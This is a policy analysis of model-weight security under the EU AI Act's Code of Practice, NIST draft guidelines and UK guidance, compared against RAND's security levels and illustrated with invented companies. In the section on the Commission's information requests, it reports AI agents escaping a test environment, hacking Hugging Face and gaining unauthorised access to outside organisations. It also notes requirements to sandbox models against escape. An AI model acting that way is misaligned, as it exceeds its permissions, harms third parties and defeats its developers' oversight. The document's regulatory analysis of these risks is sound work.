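The wording is better evidence than this kind of overlap, which would prove little on its own because many security guides recommend encryption and background checks. The first entry in Appendix 4 includes "restrictions on device and account sharing", "strong password enforcement", "strong access management tools" and "802.1x authentication". All four phrases are names of measures in a single RAND subcategory on access and credentials, at SL1, SL2, SL2 and SL3 respectively. The same entry also lists zero trust architecture (checking every request for access, even from inside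 the network) and a separate guest network, which are both in that subcategory.

Together with the definition of attackers and the earlier drafts, this makes it very likely that Appendix 4 borrows from RAND without naming it. The drafters took most of the shared material from the cumulative SL3 benchmark and two items from SL4. They also added sandboxing a model to keep it from escaping and checking training data for tampering, which have no real counterpart in RAND's lists because its report deals with people stealing the weights.

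### What Appendix 4 leaves out of SL3

A provider could implement everything in Appendix 4 and still fall well short of RAND's SL3 benchmark. Most importantly, the appendix omits the requirement for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. RAND considers this foundational at SL3 because the attacker may know of a flaw that the defender does not, and with a single layer, that flaw may be enough to expose the weights.

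The Code also omits several of RAND's SL3 access controls, including dedicated machines for the weights, a second person's approval for changes to sensitive code, and a security review before sensitive actions. Appendix 4 requires explicit authorisation, multi-factor authentication and a check of access rights at least every six months. It also requires providers to limit the number of people who can bypass the hardened interfaces, but sets no maximum. RAND suggests at most 100 people with flexible but output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies.

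Appendix 4 also requires less staffing and testing than RAND recommends for SL3. RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, including at least one person who has dealt with state-level hackers. It also recommends giving outside testers employee credentials and access to the code, setting up decoy systems that raise an alarm when someone accesses them, using suppliers as secure as the company itself, and adopting the measures in NIST SP 800-171. Appendix 4 includes none of these, although the Code does require "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" and a team that responds to alerts.

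Providers may still have to take the measures that the appendix omits. If a second layer of security is necessary to stop the criminal group in the Security Goal, Measure 6.2 requires it even though the appendix does not list it. But the AI Office would have to show that the layer is necessary, whereas under the second draft it could have cited the SL3 list.

### Measures without numbers

Much can depend on the output rate limit, but the Code does not give a number for it. The limit is meant to make copying the weights take too long to be worthwhile. RAND gives the example of a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At this rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises a large margin because a thief could compress the weights or take only the most useful part, but copying even a tenth of the model would take more than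 28 years.

A cap of two megabytes per second is also a rate limit, but an attacker could exfiltrate the same terabyte under it in less than six days. Appendix 4 requires "methods such as output rate limiting" to reduce the risk of exfiltration, and either cap reduces it to some extent. For other measures, such as those against unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, the stated objective is "prevention", so a minimal measure is harder to justify.

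RAND levels can differ in how quickly an attacker can copy model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to move from SL3 to SL4 by making covert copying take days and years instead of minutes and hours. Two providers with nominally the same measure could therefore differ by one or more levels.

### "As appropriate"

Five of the 25 entries in Appendix 4 contain the words "as appropriate". They concern encryption, confidential computing, external security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties.

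A provider cannot treat these simply as suggestions. The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If confidential computing is both available and necessary to keep the risk acceptable, the provider has to use it, even at considerable cost. Still, the provider makes the first judgement, and people can usually disagree reasonably about whether any single measure is necessary when others are in place.

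The Code's choice of which measures to make conditional is also odd. It requires integrity testing unconditionally, although RAND introduces this only at SL4. External review, which RAND considers mandatory from SL2, applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then only as appropriate. A company with a large security team can therefore conclude that it needs no outside reviewer. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because an expert in-house team can still miss its own mistakes. The AI Office may also receive no independent evidence about the companies with the most capable models, because these companies tend to have the largest security teams.

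### What the mention of RAND does

Under Measure 7.3(3), the Model Report has to describe the Security Goal, all the security measures, how they meet the goal, and the reasons for any substitute for a listed measure. Under point (c), the provider's explanation of how its measures meet the goal has to include "the extent to which they align with relevant international standards or other relevant guidance". Samwald and colleagues give RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* in brackets as an example of such guidance.

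Point (c) cites RAND's recommendations and requires the provider to report on its alignment with them, but the Code does not require any particular degree of alignment. A provider could comply with point (c) by reporting that its measures match few of the recommendations and explaining why those measures meet the Security Goal anyway. The clause mentions no RAND security level, so it does not require providers to reach one.

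A provider could probably leave RAND out altogether, because "such as" introduces an example and "or" allows a choice between standards and other guidance. A provider that reported only on its alignment with ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security, would have a good argument that it had met point (c). It could not easily argue that RAND's report is irrelevant, since the drafters chose it as their example, but the clause does not clearly require providers to report on every relevant text.

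The clause also doesn't specify whether alignment means alignment with RAND's goals or with its benchmarks. The benchmarks are the more natural reading, because the clause requires the provider's measures to align, and RAND's measures are in its benchmarks. A provider that lists and explains its departures from SL3 is using the benchmark roughly as RAND intended.

Reports on other standards may still indicate something about a provider's RAND level. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that RAND includes NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent in SL3, and standards for high-impact systems in SL4. Meeting only the SL3 standard gives a rough indication of where a provider stands, but it does not put the provider at SL3, because the standard is one of dozens of items at that level.

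### An invented example

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, has signed the Code. Its safety framework has three tiers of biological risk, which Tarn measures with tests and supervised trials. A tier 2 model gives useful help to trained biologists. A tier 3 model would let untrained people do dangerous work they could not otherwise do. Tarn's model is at tier 2, no downloadable model matches it in biology, and Tarn expects an updated version to reach tier 3 in about six months.

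The exemption does not apply, so Tarn needs a Security Goal. Since Measure 6.1 refers to expected capabilities, the goal cannot stop at tier 2. Tarn drafts this:

> Our security is meant to protect against non-state external threats and insider threats, as defined in the Code. Before any version reaches tier 3, our security will also protect against state-backed operations comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with a €10 million budget.

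The first sentence sets the minimum. The second describes the attacker Tarn has decided to expect, which is close to RAND's OC4. Describing states by a budget and a number of people makes the goal easier to test than calling them "sophisticated actors" would.

Tarn then works through Appendix 4. It keeps its encryption keys on hardware security modules instead of Trusted Platform Modules, because its weights are spread over thousands of servers and it prefers to manage the keys centrally. Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant devices that hold keys and carry out encryption without releasing them. The objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights in storage and transport. In the Model Report, Tarn explains that the keys never leave the modules, that two employees must approve any change to them, and that a hired team failed to extract a key in a three-week test. This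 is a reasonable justification because it addresses the objective and offers evidence, rather than only asserting that the solution is equally secure.

The passage on RAND reads:

> Our measures match RAND's SL3 benchmark with two exceptions. Research copies of the weights have one independent security layer instead of two, and we have not yet implemented all of NIST SP 800-171. We use two SL4 measures, confidential computing and staff integrity testing, but do not claim to meet SL4.

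This passage specifies a level, makes clear that it refers to the benchmark, and discloses the gaps. The AI Office can also see from it what to question. Tarn has promised protection against state-backed operations before tier 3, but its measures are mostly at SL3 and it has six months left. Measure 6.2 allows Tarn to implement security in stages, so it does not have to be ready yet. Measure 7.3(4) requires a high-level description of new security measures for future versions, and Tarn should use that description to explain how it will close the gap. If Tarn is not ready in time, the obvious course is to delay the new version.

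Tarn could have written a much vaguer sentence, such as "our measures are based on RAND's recommendations". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes nearly the same wording from a real developer's framework. The developer promises that measures "based on recommendations" in RAND's report will make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors "and eventually state-level actors". The quoted text gives no RAND level and no date for "eventually", and the evaluation scored it 0% for quantitative security thresholds. In a Model Report, such a sentence would arguably breach point (c), because it does not describe the *extent* of the alignment.

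### Two providers that could both comply

A second invented company, Velm, has a model with the same biological capabilities and the same prospects. Velm interprets every open term in the Code in the way that requires the least of the company.

| | Tarn | Velm |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers beyond the minimum | State-backed operations, before tier 3 | None expected |
| Confidential computing | In use | Judged unnecessary |
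| Cap on output from weight servers | 400 kilobytes an hour | 2 megabytes per second, with alarms for unusual traffic |
| Independent security layers | Two for most copies | One |
| External security review | Every year | None, because Velm considers its own team adequate |
| Alignment reported | RAND's SL3 benchmark, with exceptions | ISO/IEC 27001 only |

Velm keeps a registry of its weights, checks the backgrounds of staff who can access them, tests their integrity and carries out the other unconditional measures. It can cite wording in the Code for each of its choices. Confidential computing is required only "as appropriate" and external review only if internal expertise is inadequate, and no measure specifies a rate of output or a number of layers.

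Velm is weakest on the minimum Security Goal. If ten skilled criminals with €1 million could get through its single layer and take the weights before anyone reacted to the alarms, Velm has failed Measure 6.2, regardless of which Appendix 4 items it has completed. To comply, Velm must be secure enough against criminals and insiders, and the two companies may not differ much in that respect.

Velm and Tarn differ much more in their protection against states. An intelligence service with a stock of unknown software flaws would probably get through Velm's single layer easily, and could copy a terabyte in less than a week. At Tarn, it would have to get through two layers to reach most copies, then either wait decades for the data to transfer or find another way to get it out. A successful theft from either would give the thief the same biological capabilities, so the difference in protection does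 not reflect a difference in risk.

The AI Office could argue that Velm's reading defeats the purpose of Commitment 6, since the risk from theft must be acceptable and a state is an obvious potential thief. The Code's recitals support interpreting its terms according to their purpose. Velm would answer that the drafters had a rule on state attackers in March 2025 and later removed it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the wording of Measure 6.1 does not settle which is right.

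## How the EU can check a provider's security claims

The AI Office learns about a provider's security mainly from the provider. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand answers, and the Commission can fine providers that give misleading ones. But it is still hard for officials to tell whether a criminal group could copy a model's weights. The Commission sent its first binding questions about security in late August 2026, and no known public account of them mentions RAND's levels.

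### How a claim reaches the AI Office

A Signatory gives the AI Office two main documents, a safety framework and a Model Report. The framework describes the risk tiers and the security planned for each. The Office must get unredacted access to it within five business days of the provider confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The provider submits the Model Report before releasing the model and updates it as the risks change. A claim such as "our measures match RAND's SL3 benchmark" belongs in the Model Report.

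The provider must also include any available reports by independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. These reports would be the best evidence for an alignment claim, but a provider that considers its own expertise adequate may have none.

Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, but they can only report what they notice. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own AI agents are doing (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). She added that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. A company that doesn't notice its own agents breaking into other firms could also fail to notice a thief slowly copying its model weights.

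Employees may know about security problems that a provider's documents don't reveal. The Commission has launched a tool that lets them report possible violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. For example, an engineer could use it to report that a second security layer described in the provider's documents doesn't exist.

### The powers and their dates

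The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them.

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to newly released models, including the duty of adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information and model access, order corrective measures and impose fines |
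| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply too |

The extra time for older models makes little difference for the leading models, which are all newer. The year without enforcement mattered more. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information. In May the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

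Four articles of the Act now give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, its main powers over these providers. The first two columns follow *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), and the third applies each power to a doubtful security claim.

| Article | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for access records, the results of simulated attacks, or the reasoning behind "SL3" |
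| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others do so, and demand access to it | Find out what a thief could do with the model |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require stronger security, or keep the model off the EU market until it is in place |
| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise inadequate security or a misleading answer |

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can then evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

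Evaluating a model is of limited use for checking a provider's security claim. Sending the model questions shows how dangerous it is, and therefore how much security it needs, but reveals almost nothing about who can copy its weights. Checking that requires examining the servers and access rights, or trying to break in. Mondaq describes inspections of premises and interviews as powers over AI *systems* that the Office supervises, and lists neither among its powers over models. The Office does supervise systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, so it may be able to inspect the provider's premises when supervising those systems. It is unclear whether it could then inspect the servers that hold the weights. The most practical substitute is probably to demand the results of the provider's own simulated attacks.

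The Office also needs people who can judge the answers. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and the Commission has since added 38 people to the Office. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, Cornelißen reports. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This work improves the EU's knowledge of models much more than its knowledge of the buildings and networks where companies keep the weights.

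Under Article 93, a RAND security level could become binding on a provider. Before the Commission orders measures, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, and it can then make these binding. A provider could, for example, offer to reach the SL3 goal by a set date. No provider is known to have made such an offer.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

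Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also names Microsoft among the companies on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

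A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, and the Commission assesses their adequacy. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. They also warn that providers that have not signed may receive more requests for information.

Because Meta refused to sign the Code, it does not have to write a Model Report or explain how far its security aligns with RAND's recommendations. If it carries out a gap analysis, it will still have to compare its security with Appendix 4 and with the Code's version of RAND's OC3 attackers. The Commission has the same powers over companies that refuse to sign as over signatories, and can impose the same fines.

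### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August 2026, as Virkkunen confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq dates the information requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August. According to Borak, they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

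Most of these companies were not asked about security. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30. Virkkunen's figures are more credible because she is responsible for the requests and her figures add up to roughly the total the Commission confirmed.

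The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. She later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays a Euronews report, which she could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office sent them requests because it found those documents insufficient. The two companies may therefore have received their requests after the August round.

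The safety questions covered security, testing by independent outsiders, and monitoring of models after release. On security, the Commission asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, Mondaq reports. Constantin adds that it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model.

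The question about breaking out reflects the events of the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. RAND's levels do not cover attacks on outsiders by a company's own AI. A provider could protect its weights at SL4 and still fail to stop an agent from breaking into other people's servers, so a good answer about containment would reveal little about its RAND level.

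By early November all the companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first but that the Commission can also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The requests can precede a formal investigation, but no formal proceedings or fines were known by December 2026, although some news reports already describe the Commission as investigating the two companies.

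If the Commission does open proceedings, it may have to decide whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers these models, while Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life. The answer also affects weight security, because a developer's most valuable weights are often those of a model it has not yet released. If the lawyers are right, the legal duty to protect those weights may begin only at release, although Signatories have promised in the Code to protect them during development.

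### No known use of RAND's levels

None of the public accounts of the requests mentions RAND's levels or the Code's Security Goal. The Commission has not published its questions, so it may have asked about either. It would be natural to ask Signatories about the Security Goal, because that goal is the Code's standard for their measures.

There is also no known reference to RAND's levels in the published notes of the Signatory Taskforce (the forum where the AI Office and the Signatories discuss how to apply the Code), in AI Office guidance or in European standards work on model security. This is weak evidence about what officials use in private, because an official who has to judge whether a company's defences would stop ten skilled criminals could well consult RAND's report.

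European standards could eventually matter more than the Code, because only a harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity. If such a standard set security levels for model weights, providers would have a strong reason to adopt them.

### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million. Suppose Velm, the invented company that read every open term in its own favour, has a turnover of €2 billion. Its maximum fine would be €60 million. If Tarn, its more careful rival, has a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

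The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Velm might reasonably expect to pay much less than €60 million, and rebuilding its data centres to withstand a foreign intelligence service could cost more than that. Losing access to the EU market is a greater threat, because a withdrawal order would put €500 million a year at risk if Velm earns a quarter of its turnover there.

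Fines may work best against false statements. To fine Velm for inadequate security, the Commission would have to establish what counts as "adequate". But it can also fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. If Velm answers that it meets RAND's SL3 benchmark but has only one security layer around its weights, the Commission only has to check that claim against RAND's list of SL3 measures. It is less clear whether this rule covers a false statement in a Model Report, which the provider submits under the Code without a formal request. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask about important claims again in a formal request under Article 91.

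### What outsiders can see

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one already assessed can be exempt from publication. The AI Act also requires the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential, so outsiders cannot expect the AI Office to publish what a company leaves out.

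A provider's explanation of its alignment with RAND may therefore never become public. If the summary mentions it, readers will probably see the claim without the evidence. They cannot tell whether "aligned with SL3" refers to the goal or the benchmark unless the company specifies which, and they cannot inspect the servers either way. They can also learn little from the AI Office's silence, because officials may have checked the claim and accepted it, or may not have looked at it yet.

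Some of this secrecy is justified. Tarn admits in its Model Report that research copies of its weights have one layer of security instead of two. The AI Office needs to know this, but publishing it would show thieves which copies to target. Tarn could safely publish less sensitive facts, such as the security level it claims, whether by that it means the goal or the benchmark, and who last reviewed its security and when. An outsider could then at least ask the reviewer whether Tarn describes the findings fairly.

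## Guidance from safety institutes and international bodies

Outside the EU, governments and international bodies have mostly published voluntary advice on protecting model weights, and none of the documents discussed here is known to require a RAND level. Draft US guidelines cite RAND's work and advise developers to match their security to the attackers they expect. The UK government lists security controls for all kinds of AI systems. The main international texts are too general to imply any particular level of protection.

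### The American guidelines on misuse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency responsible for technical standards. Its AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024, two months after RAND's report. The guidelines cover the deliberate use of powerful models to cause harm, for instance to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

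The third of NIST's seven objectives was to "manage the risks of model theft". Theft raises the risk of misuse because the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, and the thief may be able to undo even the safeguards built into it. For example, if a developer filters data on viruses and toxins out of a model's training, someone who steals the weights can train the model on those data afterwards.

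The draft advised developers to take three steps against model theft. First, they should assess the risk of theft by each relevant attacker, based on that attacker's "resources, motivations, tactics, and sophistication". NIST cites *Securing AI Model Weights* in a note to this recommendation. Second, before developing a model, they should combine their estimate of its dangerous capabilities with the probability of theft and compare the result with the risk they are willing to accept. If the risk is too high, they should change their plans or halt development. Third, they should maintain enough security to prevent theft, with stronger protection for more dangerous models.

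Suppose that Tarn, the careful company from the earlier examples, estimates a 4% chance per year that a criminal group steals its weights, and a 1% chance that the group then uses them for a serious attack. The yearly risk of a serious attack by that group is 1 in 2,500, which Tarn compares with its own limit. RAND's levels would help with only part of this calculation. They describe the criminal group and indicate that a system at SL3 would likely stop it, but they don't give a probability of theft, so Tarn would have to estimate the 4% itself.

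NIST cites the RAND report but names no security level there. The citation is well placed, though, because RAND uses its five classes to sort attackers by their resources.

### What changed in the second draft

The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, according to NIST (2025). The table compares the two drafts' advice on theft.

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the third objective | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
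| Judging attackers | Assess the risk from each one by its resources, motivations, tactics and sophistication | Consider possible attackers' motivations and sophistication |
| Comparison with the company's risk limit | A separate step before development | No separate step for theft |
| Halting development | Until the risk of theft is within the company's limit | When the company learns of an increased risk, until it has managed that risk adequately |
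| Insiders | Limit access to the weights | Limit access or require two people to act together |
| Standards | Government guidance and international standards in general | Also names NIST SP 800-53 and NIST's framework for secure software |
| Where NIST cites RAND on weight security | Judging attackers | Judging attackers, preventing large data transfers, and protecting dangerous biological or chemical capabilities |

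NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) thus cites RAND more often than the first draft did, but its recommendations to developers are less demanding. Dropping the separate comparison with a risk limit matters more than adding the words "if necessary", because the first draft already limited its advice to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse. In the first draft, NIST asked developers to decide before training how much risk of theft they would accept. In the second, it still tells them to consider their risk tolerance when they plan safeguards, but no longer asks them to apply it to theft before training.

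NIST also dropped a recommendation that developers "define security goals and a timeline for achieving those goals". The EU Code later required something similar of its signatories. The phrase is common in security work, so the similarity does not show that the European drafters took it from NIST.

NIST's second draft kept one strict recommendation from the first, that a company develop a model whose safety depends on keeping it confidential only if the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. A developer that followed this advice would delay training a dangerous model until its security was ready. But NIST lets the developer decide what counts as sufficient.

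The passages closest to RAND's approach are in two new appendices. For chemical and biological risks, NIST says a company may not need the highest levels of information security for its weights unless it expects "sophisticated high-resource actors". Simple access restrictions can keep out less capable actors. The advice for cyber risks is stricter because people who want a model for hacking may be able to obtain it by hacking. NIST therefore asks whether the company's security would stop the attackers it has identified, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors".

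Together these passages describe the kind of sliding scale that the EU drafts lacked, where the protection a model needs depends on what it can do and who would want to steal it. In practice the strictest case will often set the level of protection, because a model has only one set of weights. A company whose model is dangerous in both biology and hacking has to protect it against the stronger of the two sets of attackers.

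However, NIST does not define these attackers. "Sophisticated high-resource actors" could mean a well-funded criminal group or the intelligence service of a major power. RAND's classes separate the two, so if NIST had adopted them, developers with the same threat in mind would at least have described it the same way.

### An unfinished document

Five days after the second draft's release, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidelines, although the draft also relied on an older statute. NIST invited comments until 15 March 2025. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. There is no known final version of the guidelines.

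In March 2026, Werner updated *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) to call the guide an active initiative "as of August 14, 2025". This is weak evidence of progress, because that date was seven months old and NIST has not confirmed the status. Developers can still use the draft as advice, but should not claim that following it means complying with a finished federal standard.

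### The UK's lists of controls

The UK government published its first official text on the subject, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, in October 2023, before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The paper includes securing model weights among nine areas of good practice. It came too early to use RAND's security levels, since RAND's final report appeared seven months later.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the more detailed British text, the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, in January 2025. It has no legal connection with the EU Code. It groups its provisions under thirteen principles, such as training staff about AI threats and designing systems for security as well as performance. Its definition of a developer covers any business, organisation or individual that creates or adapts an AI model or system.

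The UK code is also based on guidance that predates RAND's report. DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* says the department based the code on the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023. The department could have added RAND's levels when it revised the code after consulting the public in summer 2024, but there is no sign that it did.

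Respondents to the consultation wanted more help putting the code into practice, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The department commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and officials from the department and the NCSC reviewed each version. For each provision, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* sets out the threat, example measures and further reading, then applies the measures to four kinds of project, from a chatbot built on another company's model to a large model whose developer sells access to it.

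One provision, for example, requires organisations to include AI security in their staff training, because employees may not recognise attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. A company that sells access to its own model should cover poisoning, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and data protection in this training. A small organisation building an openly available model can have its staff teach themselves from public material.

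The guide's main list of references includes documents from the NCSC, NIST, the American and Singaporean cybersecurity agencies, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security. The list does not include RAND's report. Sotiropoulos describes the list as incomplete, so the omission does not prove that he rejected the report.

RAND's levels would also have been a poor fit for most of the guide's readers. One of the guide's examples is a small shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model, so the shop has no weights to protect and no reason to prepare for a foreign intelligence service. But for the company with its own large model, a baseline is only a starting point, because a minimum that a charity or local council can meet is unlikely to stop the attackers a frontier developer should expect.

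The department intended the code to become an international standard through ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published it as Technical Specification 104 223 in April 2025. Publication by ETSI alone does not make a document a harmonised standard under EU law. The specification is not known to include a RAND level either.

### International promises and reports

In its second draft, NIST suggests that developers align their public reports with two international texts, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the G7's code of conduct. Each covers weight security in a sentence or two.

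Leading AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the month RAND published its report. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect their unreleased weights. A company could keep this promise by spending heavily even if its weights remained easy to steal, but it would break a promise to meet the SL3 goal if a criminal group could probably steal them. The commitments may have had more effect indirectly, because the companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, in which they could name a RAND level.

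The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, also before RAND's final report. The code calls for physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and mentions securing model weights as an example. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code, a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow it. A company could choose to mention SL3 in its answers, but readers would have to rely on the company's word.

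The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 and again in February 2026, is a research review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who also led the drafting group on security for the EU Code. It summarises evidence for governments and does not recommend policies, so it could cite RAND's levels but could not require one. Even a favourable citation would only show that the experts considered the work relevant.

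### Controls and attackers

General cybersecurity guidance usually takes one of two forms. Secure-development principles, such as the NCSC's, describe good practice at each stage of a system's life, from design to daily operation. Control lists, such as NIST SP 800-53, set out specific protections, like restricting who can open a file. The UK code and its guide combine the two forms.

RAND's SL3 benchmark is also a list of controls, but RAND starts with a particular class of attacker and lists the controls meant to stop it.

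Control lists are easier to check, and they suit organisations that don't know who might attack them. They also cover more than theft, including poisoned data and leaks of personal information. Certification is easier too, because standards bodies and the certification industry are used to turning lists of provisions into tests. Sotiropoulos leaves it to them to decide how to verify compliance.

A company can't tell from a control list when it has done enough. Guidance writers try to solve this by asking for "proportionate" measures. Sotiropoulos, for instance, defines "regularly" by risk, so it can mean anything from continuously to once a year. That is sensible for a document with so many different readers, but someone still has to assess the risk, and the risk of theft depends mostly on who might attempt it.

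A frontier developer needs both RAND's classes of attackers, to decide which ones its security has to stop, and a detailed list of protections, to check that it hasn't missed the ordinary ones. NIST's second draft similarly asks developers to consider their attackers and to adopt existing standards.

### An engineer who copies the weights

Suppose an engineer at Tarn has accepted a job with a competitor and wants to take the model with her. Her work gives her access to a research copy of the weights, which she plans to copy to a portable drive. She is working alone and has no special hacking tools.

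Sotiropoulos lists model theft as a threat, and his guide includes access control, logging and monitoring among its measures. Tarn can give each employee an account with limited permissions and record every large transfer. These permissions would keep the sales department away from the weights, but the engineer would still have access because she needs them for her job. If someone reviews the log every Monday and she leaves on Friday, the review will come too late to stop her, though the record of what she did will help the police. Tarn could therefore have access control and logging in place and still be unable to stop her, although a good auditor would suggest adding an automatic alarm.

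NIST's second draft deals with insiders more directly. It advises developers to consider malicious employees, suggests hiring testers to see how hard the security is to get around, and recommends protections "such as" limiting access or requiring two people to act together. The two-person requirement would probably stop the engineer, unless she could deceive or recruit a colleague. But a company could also follow the advice by only cutting access from 400 people to 200, and she might be one of the 200.

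NIST's new term, "unauthorised access", also fits the engineer badly, and the first draft's word, "theft", described her plan better. In a footnote, NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, which it describes as breaking into a system without having been given any access, from misuse of legitimate access. The engineer already has access, so an objective about unauthorised access, read literally, doesn't cover her. NIST clearly means to include her, though, since it discusses insiders under that objective.

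She belongs to OC3 on RAND's scale. If she could take a working copy, Tarn does not meet the SL3 goal, however many controls it has. The most useful measure against her in RAND's benchmark is the copy-resistant interface, which would let her run her experiments without having the file.

If a foreign intelligence service recruits her, it could give her unknown software flaws, specialised equipment and instructions on avoiding the alarms. A control list would stay the same, because it describes Tarn's protections, not her backers. Under RAND's system she would count as part of a state operation, so Tarn would need SL4 or even SL5, depending on how much the state was prepared to spend.

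This is the main advantage of defining security by the attacker, but it also makes security harder to check. Tarn can't know in advance who might recruit its staff. It can ask a tester to play the engineer, with her permissions and a month to prepare, and a successful theft would prove that the security is too weak. A failed attempt would be less conclusive, since the tester might have missed a route that a professional spy would find. An auditor with a list of controls gets a clearer result, but checking whether those controls are in place is easier than determining whether they would stop the attacker.

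### How each document uses RAND's work

| Document | Date | Use of RAND's levels or report | What it offers on weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* | October 2023 | None; predates RAND's final report | Securing weights as one of nine areas of practice |
| G7 code of conduct and reporting framework | October 2023 and February 2025 | None known | General call for security; voluntary questionnaire |
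| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | None known | Promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights |
| NIST, first draft | July 2024 | Cited reference | Assessing the risk of theft by each attacker |
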